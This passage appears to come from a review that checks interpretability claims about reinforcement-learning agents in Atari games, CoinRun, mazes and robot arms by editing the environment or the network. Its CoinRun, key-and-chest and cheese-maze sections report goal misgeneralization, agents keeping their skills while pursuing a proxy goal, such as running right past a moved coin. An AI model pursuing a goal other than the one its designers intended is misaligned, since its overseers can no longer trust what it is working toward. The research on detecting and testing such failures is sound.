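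Beylier and colleagues also tested agents trained on custom versions of Pong with two balls, in trials where an agent could reach only one of them. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference.

Nobody seems to have repeated the tunnel, score or enemy edits on other agents. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, still describe validating saliency maps for game agents as an open problem, and note that Greydanus and colleagues verified theirs only in the case of the hint pixels. They have rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can calculate gradients through the game program, from a pixel back to the memory or the joystick. Because every step of the program is known, researchers can check whether an attribution method finds the true cause of each pixel. So far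 they have demonstrated this only for the path from joystick to screen, and the system explains the console rather than a trained agent.

### Verdicts on the claims

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A Breakout agent aims at tunnels (Atrey and colleagues) | Saliency did not follow the tunnel, and the researchers did not measure where the ball went | Fails for saliency; aiming untested |
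| An Amidar agent uses the score to find its way (Atrey and colleagues) | Changing the score changed the reward, but there was no control edit and no comparison of paths | Partly survives |
| An Amidar agent identifies nearby enemies and avoids them (Atrey and colleagues) | The saliency data are too noisy to decide; in Tosch and colleagues' test, an agent died quickly near enemies that had left their timetable | Identifying enemies undecided; avoidance fails in Tosch and colleagues' test |
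| Agents trained with hint pixels rely on them (Greydanus and colleagues) | The training made the hints reliable and the maps highlighted them, but nobody edited the hints afterwards | Well supported, but not tested by an edit |
| DQN and QR-DQN agents rely on the bricks in Breakout (Beylier and colleagues) | Recolouring the bricks cost them almost all their reward, and the control edit did not | Survives |
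| Agents prefer the more salient of two balls in Pong (Beylier and colleagues) | They mostly went for that ball, even after a colour swap | Survives |

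## Removing a cue: Pong and simplified Atari games

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. A player scores a point when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. In the Atari version, the agent controls the right-hand paddle and the game's program controls the left. Researchers report the agent's points minus its opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21.

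Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat this opponent in over 95% of games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. They watched it play and thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top, but the saliency maps changed their minds. As the ball approached, little was bright in the maps except the agent's own paddle, and the ball was dark. After the kill shot, only the ball was bright. They concluded that, because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, the agent had found a precise series of moves that reliably scores, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

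They did not edit the game to check this. The dark ball is also weak evidence that the agent ignored the ball, because their method blurs only the current frame and the agent could have worked out where the ball was from its memory of earlier frames. A researcher could instead shift the ball in mid-flight. An agent carrying out a fixed series of moves should then miss it.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained quite different maps from Pong agents they had trained with PPO. The ball and both paddles were bright, and maps of DQN agents looked similar. Most people would take this to mean that the agent follows the ball and watches its opponent. These maps don't contradict the earlier ones, since they come from different networks with different training.

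### Why an agent can play Pong without watching the ball

Delfosse and colleagues found a reason to doubt the obvious reading in another kind of agent, which they call a SCoBot. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree. A researcher can read the tree to see which comparisons led to any given move.

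In Pong, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This works because the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. To measure how closely the paddle follows the ball, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames.

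| Measure | Value | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.6% | The heights themselves |
| Spearman correlation | 99.5% | The heights after ranking them |
| Kendall correlation | 96.4% | Whether the paddle is higher whenever the ball is higher, over all pairs of moments |

A rough calculation shows that an agent that copied the vertical position of its opponent's paddle would usually hit the ball. With a Pearson correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's vertical position from the opponent's paddle gives an error of √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the 156-pixel range over which the agent's paddle can move, its position has a standard deviation of 156/√12 ≈ 45 pixels. The typical error is therefore about 4 pixels, which is small compared with the 16-pixel height of the agent's paddle.

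The opponent's paddle may even be a better cue than the ball, because the game draws the ball with a flicker. But the correlation between paddle and ball could be somewhat lower in skilled play, because a good agent wins points when the opponent fails to keep up with the ball, whereas a random agent loses nearly every point.

### Hiding the opponent, then freezing it

If the agents place their paddles by looking at the opponent, they should fail when they can't see it. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The PPO agents, which had averaged 16.4 in ordinary Pong, fell to the level of random play, as did the SCoBots. DQN agents dropped by a similar amount.

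Pong is still playable when the opponent is hidden. The researchers trained new SCoBots without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as the earlier SCoBots, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. So training could have produced an agent that used the ball and scored about the same in ordinary games.

But a screen with only one paddle was new to the original agents, so they may simply have been confused. A second edit, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent on the screen and breaking its link with the ball. At every step, the program does the following:

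1. It finds out which way the ball is moving. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. The earlier version, by Delfosse and colleagues in *HackAtari*, compares the ball's current position with its previous one.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's height with its earlier value, so the paddle stays where it is.
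3. If the ball is moving away from the agent, the program changes nothing, and the opponent chases the ball as usual.

The opponent hits the ball, stands still until the agent returns it, and then starts moving again. It therefore gives the agent no useful information when the agent has to position its own paddle.

The table gives the results from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The agents' scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. The last column compares each player's lead over random play before and after the edit. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions.

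| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 | −18% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six ordinary deep-learning agents went from winning to losing heavily in the edited game, LazyEnemy. This game is no harder to learn than ordinary Pong. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game but −12.6 in LazyEnemy, while agents trained on LazyEnemy scored 18.1 in it.

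This is strong evidence that the five agents depend on the opponent, but the papers report only scores and not where the agents' paddles went. An agent that copies its opponent should move to the height of the frozen paddle, whereas a confused agent could go anywhere. The papers also don't report a control edit for Pong, such as hiding the score display. The agents still won about six points a game, more than random play achieves, so they may make some use of the ball.

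IMPALA's small loss shows that training on Pong doesn't inevitably produce the shortcut. IMPALA may not have lost anything, since its two confidence intervals overlap. The paper suggests that the type of network affects how well agents adapt, and its main text describes IMPALA's network as more complex than the others. But according to the appendix, the PPO agents also had an IMPALA-style network. If so, the network is unlikely to explain the difference in Pong.

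### Making games easier for people

The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, including LazyEnemy. (The paper's text also mentions 30, but its tables list 32.) The agents were trained only on the original games, using six algorithms: DQN, three of its relatives (MDQN, i-DQN and C51), PPO and IMPALA. C51 agents were available for only 12 games. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten with each of three seeds.

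Most of the edits should make a game easier. To check this, the researchers recruited people to test 15 of the edits, one per game. Of 160 participants, 128 remained after exclusions according to the appendix, though the main text also gives 134. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the edited version for 15.

To compare players with very different scores, the paper defines performance change as

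PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is the player's score in the original game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same quantities in the variation. A PC of −100% means that the player has lost its whole lead over random play.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars, and from 997 to 674 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changes the maze. IMPALA handled the edits best of the six algorithms overall, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Bowling counts as one of those ten even though IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, because random play scores about 90 in that variation.

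### Was the comparison with people fair?

For most of the games, the human results make difficulty an unlikely explanation for the agents' losses. But they probably make the variations look easier than they are, because everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to experience. The researchers could have measured this by giving some participants another 15 minutes of the original game instead of the variation.

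At least some participants, unlike the agents, were also told what had changed. The sample instructions for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, include the sentence "All cars are stopped."

In some games, people's scores had little room to fall. The participants were already losing at Pong by about 15 points, only 5 better than random play. A gain of 3 points therefore counts as +55%, while IMPALA's loss of 3 points counts as −10%. People who could win at Pong would provide a more convincing baseline, since LazyEnemy could lower their scores.

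Retraining agents on the edited game is a useful second check, and *HackAtari* reports it for some other variations:

| Edit | PPO, original game | Same agents, edited game | PPO trained on the edited game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway: all cars move at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

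In the larger study, people did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, so the human baseline can't rule out that the maze is harder. But the retrained agents did almost as well there as in the original maze, which suggests that the new maze isn't much harder to learn.

### A shortcut or poor adaptation?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* concludes that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores support the weaker claim that what the agents learned works only in a narrow range of situations. To identify a shortcut, a researcher has to say which cue the agent uses and predict what it will do when that cue misleads it, and most of the 32 edits had no such prediction.

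In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. All six agents scored at least 6,000 in the original game and less than 100 without the monkeys and coconuts, whereas people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. But the game awards points for punching monkeys, and in *HackAtari* this earned about 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey. The agents had learned to do what scored the most points, and the edit removed that source of points. The drop in their scores confirms that they had not learned to rescue the joey, but it doesn't show that they had mistaken one cue for another.

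The retrained Kangaroo agents scored zero for a similar reason. With no monkeys to punch, an untrained agent almost never earns points, so it has almost nothing to learn from. When the researchers also started the kangaroo on a random floor, which was sometimes close to the joey, agents learned to reach the joey.

In Seaquest, removing the enemies also removes the targets that earn most agents their points. The C51 agents fell from about 124,000 to 0.

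Other results look more like fragility. In Space Invaders, the researchers moved the player's shields to the right by one pixel or by three. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 with the smaller shift and to 475 with the larger one, while PPO's rose from 1,406 to 1,533 with the smaller shift and fell to 1,158 with the larger one. DQN's drop is at least as likely to come from a network that reacts badly to small changes as from one that uses the shields' exact position to aim. The latter would be a strange explanation of DQN's ordinary play.

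Freeway is the most puzzling case. With all the cars stopped, people doubled their score, from 18 to 36, but four of the six agents almost never got across. An agent that has learned to wait for cars to pass might wait forever. Yet in another variation with stopped cars, called "stop all cars edge", some of the same agents did better than in the original game:

| Version of Freeway | PPO | MDQN | IMPALA |
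|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 34 | 33 |
| All cars stopped | 8 | 0 | 35 |
| "Stop all cars edge" | 39 | 40 | 11 |

If PPO and MDQN only needed moving traffic, they should have failed in both variations. The positions of the stopped cars seem to matter, and they affect IMPALA in the opposite way. Someone who tested only one variation could have been confident in a wrong explanation. To find the right one, a researcher would have to move the stopped cars one at a time and record where the chicken stops.

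### Colour changes and agents that receive objects

Some edits change only colours. The table compares three ordinary agents with the version of PPO that uses binary masks, which show the network where the objects are but not what colour they are.

| Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
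| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 278 |
| Freeway: all cars turn black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 33 |
| River Raid: new game colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 7,958 → 7,850 |

Recolouring the boxer or the Breakout paddle and ball ruined the DQN and PPO agents' play but didn't make people play worse. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, all three ordinary agents scored below random play (about 1,476). The changes barely affected the agent with binary masks. This shows that the ordinary agents did badly because they failed to recognise the objects, since an agent that doesn't need to recognise them by colour could still play.

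The two Breakout edits act as controls for each other. Recolouring the bricks did not measurably harm DQN or PPO, even though the bricks cover far more of the screen than the paddle and ball, so the agents were not reacting to just any new colour.

The result for DQN also counts against a general claim that DQN agents rely on the look of the bricks. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks too, but they tested different trained agents, and the new colours may also have differed in brightness. Atari agents usually receive greyscale images, which preserve only the brightness of a colour. The claim may therefore hold only for some agents or some colours.

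Object-based agents do less well when the rules or the layout change. SCoBots were the most robust, with performance losses below 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but all the object-based agents performed much worse in most of the games where the edit changed how the game works. All of them scored 0 in Kangaroo without the monkeys. The agents received a simplified description of the scene, so strange-looking images can't have caused these failures. An agent can therefore identify every object correctly and still have learned a rule that works only in the original game.

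In Pong, the two agents with masks kept most of their lead when the opponent froze. Both could still see the opponent, so they had apparently learned to rely on it less. The original SCoBots also received objects as input, but they fell to the level of random play when the opponent disappeared, so receiving objects doesn't prevent the shortcut. The SCoBots were useful because the researchers could read the rule in the decision tree and work out which edit would break it.

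### Verdicts on Pong and the simplified games

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent uses a fixed series of moves and has overfitted to its opponent | Saliency maps only; nobody edited the game for this agent | Untested |
| PPO and DQN agents play Pong by tracking the ball, as maps with a bright ball and paddles suggest | They failed when the opponent was hidden or stood still, although the ball was unchanged | Fails |
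| Pong agents place their paddle by looking at the opponent's, as a SCoBot's decision tree suggests | Both edits had the predicted effect on PPO and DQN, but IMPALA lost little; no paddle positions or control edit | Survives for PPO and DQN; fails for IMPALA |
| Deep agents recognise important objects partly by their colour | Recolouring the boxer, or the Breakout paddle and ball, was disastrous, and the agent with binary masks was unaffected; recolouring bricks gave mixed results | Survives for some objects |
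| Deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts in Atari games | Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games, but most edits didn't isolate a cue, and some removed the agents' source of points | Partly survives |

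## Moving the goal: CoinRun and maze agents

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits. The layouts vary, but the coin, the only source of reward, is always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that chases the coin and one that simply runs right will both do well, like the two toy networks in the corridor, so it's hard to tell them apart without moving the coin.

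### Finding features for coins and buzzsaws

In 2020, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues published an attribution study of an agent they had trained on ordinary CoinRun. The agent's network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a policy and a value estimate, which is roughly the time-discounted probability that the agent will reach the coin.

To find out what kinds of object the network recognised, Hilton and colleagues applied attribution to a hidden layer, the third of five that process the image. Each of the layer's 32 channels is a grid laid out like the screen, and it becomes active wherever a certain pattern appears.

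They first measured how much each activation contributed to the value estimate, using a method called integrated gradients. Let A be the layer's activations and F(A) the value estimate that the rest of the network calculates from them. The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual size and averages the gradients along the way:

attribution = A × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα (separately for each activation)

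These attributions add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the layer switched off.

Hilton and colleagues then reduced the 32 channels to a handful of features by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to attributions from a few thousand frames. This method approximates a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was a weighted combination of channels, and most were close to a single channel. The team labelled each pattern after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly, using labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left".

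The resulting display coloured each object by type and showed whether it raised or lowered the value estimate. Coins usually raised it and enemies usually lowered it. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin.

Some features responded to more than their labels suggest. The coin feature also responded to a small square in the corner of the screen that shows the player's speed, when the player was running right at full speed. Hilton and colleagues also warned that attribution can't reliably divide credit between things that always occur together, such as the coin and the long wall beside it. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin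 and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and its estimates in ordinary levels would be much the same.

### Blinding the network and hiding the buzzsaws

To test the buzzsaw and enemy features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is the list of 32 numbers that defines a feature, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes from any set of activations the part that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that later layers no longer received the feature. If the explanation was right, the agent should now run into that kind of object and still avoid the others.

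They also edited the game to make the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, though the buzzsaws could still kill the agent. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Network without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
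| Network without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind. On its own, this looks like a nearly complete success. But a network that couldn't detect buzzsaws at all should fail about as often as one that receives no image of them, and the invisible buzzsaws caused far more failures. The network edit produced only

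(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 39%

of the increase that the environment edit produced. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating their procedure to find them, but could not get beyond about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities.

The invisible buzzsaws make a good benchmark because the edit is unlikely to confuse the agent. A frame with a hidden buzzsaw looks like a frame from a level with no buzzsaw there, and the agent had seen many of those. The agent also rarely failed for other reasons, which suggests that it was playing normally.

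The enemy edit has no such benchmark, so nobody knows how much of the network's enemy detection that feature explains. The edit was also less specific, since failures from right-moving enemies rose from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps partly because enemies can turn around. Hilton and colleagues did not publish either kind of edit for the coin.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then put the coin in random places they could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers also tested Hilton and colleagues' published agent, which did the same.

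Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. An agent can also fail by losing its abilities, for example by getting stuck or running into enemies. When an agent fails after any environment edit, only the first kind of failure reveals much about its goal.

The agents still picked up the moved coin quite often, because it was sometimes in their way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that kept moving and jumping right, whatever was on the screen, got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Without the program as a baseline, 59% might have looked like moderate success at finding coins.

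Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their agents hit the coin slightly more often than this, even when the coin had never been moved in training. The coin may therefore have had a weak effect on where the agents went, but one far too weak to make them seek it out.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, by roughly a factor of three according to one reader of the early results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper by Shah and colleagues, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. So the network and training algorithm could produce an agent that seeks the coin, but ordinary CoinRun levels provided too little incentive to do so.

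The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with another edit, which made the wall permeable. If the wall was the goal, an agent should stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The Wilson interval for the true rate is about 97% to 100%.

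### Was the agent misdirected or confused?

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish a misdirected agent from a confused one. Take the path that the agent followed and calculate its probability under two assumptions. The first, p_agent, is the average probability of the path over agents that each head for some goal. The second, p_device, is the average over simple devices that respond in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of them. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

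P(goal-directed | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

They tried this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, although it missed the actual goal. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the test shows that the formula gives sensible results, but not that it works on trained agents. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in a game as large as CoinRun, where the best evidence that the agents weren't confused is that they kept crossing difficult levels without dying.

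The same paper reports a case in which the agent pursued a means to its reward as if it were the reward. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen, which suggests that it was drawn to anything that looked like a key.

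### What attribution showed after the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and their colleagues wondered how an agent could ignore an object to which its network seemed to assign value. In an early write-up, they applied Hilton's tools to levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and there was no longer one clear coin feature. Coins appeared in the example patches for several features, some of which also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers considered these results inconclusive.

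Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the attribution analysis:

- The game exists in two versions. The published network had learned on the original, which shows the player's speed in the corner, while the moved-coin levels came from a later version that doesn't. The images were therefore stranger to the network than the researchers had realised.
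- They had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The old coin feature might still have received some attribution but been too weak to be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring them in the edited ones.
- A drop in attribution could mean that the feature responded less to the coin, or that the rest of the network gave the same response less weight.
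- The example patches show only the strongest responses, so a feature with a slight sensitivity to coins might appear to be mainly about them.

The first problem may be worse than it sounds, because the coin feature responded to the speed display. Removing the display could have changed that feature for reasons unrelated to the coin. Nobody seems to have published the analysis that Hilton suggested.

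In the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, Langosco and colleagues take a more direct approach. They compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps of the value estimate supported this result, highlighting the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers note that the maps alone could not rule out some influence from the coin.

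When the wall was permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, but the agent ran on as the estimate fell. This shows that the agent was not heading for the wall, although someone who had only the maps might have concluded that it was. The policy and the value estimate had learned different substitutes for the coin, and only the policy chooses the actions.

### Detecting, valuing and pursuing a coin

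Readers who see a bright coin on an attribution map and conclude that the agent wants it are making three claims, and each needs its own test. Many would have predicted that Hilton and colleagues' agent would follow a moved coin, although Hilton and colleagues did not predict this themselves.

Saying that the network *detects* coins means that something inside it responds to coins and not to other things. To test this, a researcher could add and remove a coin in many otherwise identical frames and record how the coin feature responds. The feature was clear in ordinary levels, but coins there always appeared with a wall, so the feature may have been responding to the wall. In the moved-coin levels, the dispute over methods leaves the question unresolved.

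Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, concluded that their CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. They trained a second network to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. When this network received the screen image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. With the activations as input, it seemed to be responding to ledges, where the coin often was.

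This is suggestive, but the agent may have detected the coin in an earlier layer, like the one Hilton and colleagues studied, and discarded the information before the second-to-last layer. Calling for help near ledges may also have worked well enough that the helper didn't learn to detect coins. A better test would be to train a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is present.

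The claim that the network *values* coins means that a coin raises its estimate of future reward. The comparison of 950 images tests this directly, and the claim failed for the agent Langosco and colleagues trained. Nobody has reported the same comparison for Hilton's agent, whose value estimate may well depend on the coin in ordinary levels.

The claim that the agent *pursues* coins means that it will go where the coin is. This failed for both agents.

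### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues separated an object from its position by moving the coin, and they also tried to separate two properties of one object, its colour and its shape. In an early version of the experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always chose the star. In the ICML version, the agent learned to find a yellow line, then chose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. The obvious explanation is that the agent had learned to seek the colour and not the shape.

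Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a serious flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made line-shaped objects disappear completely about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. The agent was therefore often choosing between a gem and nothing. A person watching the full-sized game would never notice this confound, but researchers can easily avoid it by looking at the images the network receives.

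In the small maze they built for their own tests, both objects were always visible, and their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But colour alone can't explain why many agents chose a green line over the gem, because a green line matches the yellow line only in shape.

Their explanation is that the color channel an agent relies on depends on the random seed. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red values alone or the green values alone. If it uses green, a green line looks just like the line it learned to find. If it uses red, the green line is hard to see and the yellow gem is the closest match.

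If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, a fairly strong relationship but weaker than the researchers had expected.

Another prediction failed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel is useful, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the original line in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen it. Instead they split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why. The colour-channel explanation is better than "colour, not shape", but it is incomplete.

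### Changing what a robot sees

Recent studies of appearance have mostly moved from mazes to robots. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers often test these models with new backgrounds, textures or lighting, but usually to measure robustness. *ForceBand* (2026), for example, describes a robot that could still pick up, squeeze and place objects against a new background, but squeezed with a somewhat different force. This shows that appearance affects the force, though the researchers were not testing an explanation.

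Some studies edit the images to find out which parts a model depends on. *VLA-Trace* (2026) painted over parts of the camera image with background. Hiding the target object reduced the success rate of a model called π₀.₅ by about 76 percentage points. For another model, OpenVLA, hiding the target reduced it by about 48 points and hiding the robot's own arm by about 69. The 69-point drop may partly be due to how unfamiliar an image without the arm is to the model. *DeRail* (2026) reports that removing much of the background left a robot's first movements largely unchanged. Seeing the arm beside an object seemed to be enough to start a familiar movement, even when the instruction was to remain still.

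Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, come closer to testing attributions. They calculate what share of a model's attribution falls on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task, and find that this share predicts how well the model performs under new conditions. This is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't test a specific claim, such as that a robot reaches for a cup because of its red handle.

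Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran the clearest recent test of a stated explanation by moving an object instead of changing its appearance. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, they asked whether robot models aim for the object they are told to pick up or replay a movement towards a fixed place. They recorded π₀.₅'s activations during one task and inserted them during another. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. They then repeated this on a real robot arm and moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording and closed on empty air or whatever else was there.

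Grant and colleagues interpret this as a movement program tied to fixed coordinates. But the inserted activations came from a scene in which the object was at the old position. A robot that works out an object's position from the camera each time would also store that position in its activations, and inserting them would send the arm to the same place. The experiment shows that the activations carry a location, but not whether the robot got it from memory or from the camera.

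The control condition, with no inserted activations, is more informative about ordinary behaviour. The arm went to the object's new position, so this robot was not simply replaying a route to a memorised place, at least for shifts of this size. Other models may still rely on memorised routes, and some fail when objects move only slightly.

None of these robot studies swaps a texture to test an explanation from an attribution map. The nearest examples in games are the colour changes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, which mostly tested general robustness, and the villager under leaves that Jucys and colleagues showed their Minecraft agent.

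### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

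This agent had more than one goal. Mini and colleagues tested it in 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separated. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The closer the cheese was to the point where the routes separated, the more likely the agent was to reach it. Using three measures of distance, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

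They then looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese. They moved the cheese around a maze, watched the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network, and found 11 whose activity seemed to follow the cheese. The explanation to test was that these channels affect the agent's choices by representing where the cheese is.

Their first test had a main edit and a control edit, both of which replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. In the main edit, the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. In the control edit, the cheese was in the same place, and the move changed in 11%. The explanation predicts a large difference between the two, but it also predicts a control figure close to zero, so the channels probably carry some other information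 about the maze as well.

Next, they tried to steer the agent to places of their choice. They removed the cheese, picked a square, and set a single activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to a high value. To measure the effect, they took the probability of each move on the direct path to the square and calculated the geometric mean:

(π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Taking the nth root makes short and long paths comparable. Averaged over all the squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the result was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all 11 channels. This difference compounds over a path. If every move had the average probability, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰) with channel 55 alone and about 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰) with all 11 channels.

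Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues show this in a heat map but do not give an average. They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. The invisible buzzsaws similarly revealed other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The argument is somewhat weaker here. Making a buzzsaw invisible removes all visual information about it, so the shortfall in the other edit must come from something the researchers missed. The cheese edits add information, and setting one activation by hand may poorly imitate the activity real cheese produces. The 11 channels could be a complete account and still respond less well to a crude signal than to a natural one. To check, the researchers could copy the channels' activity from a maze with real cheese on the target square and compare the path probabilities again.

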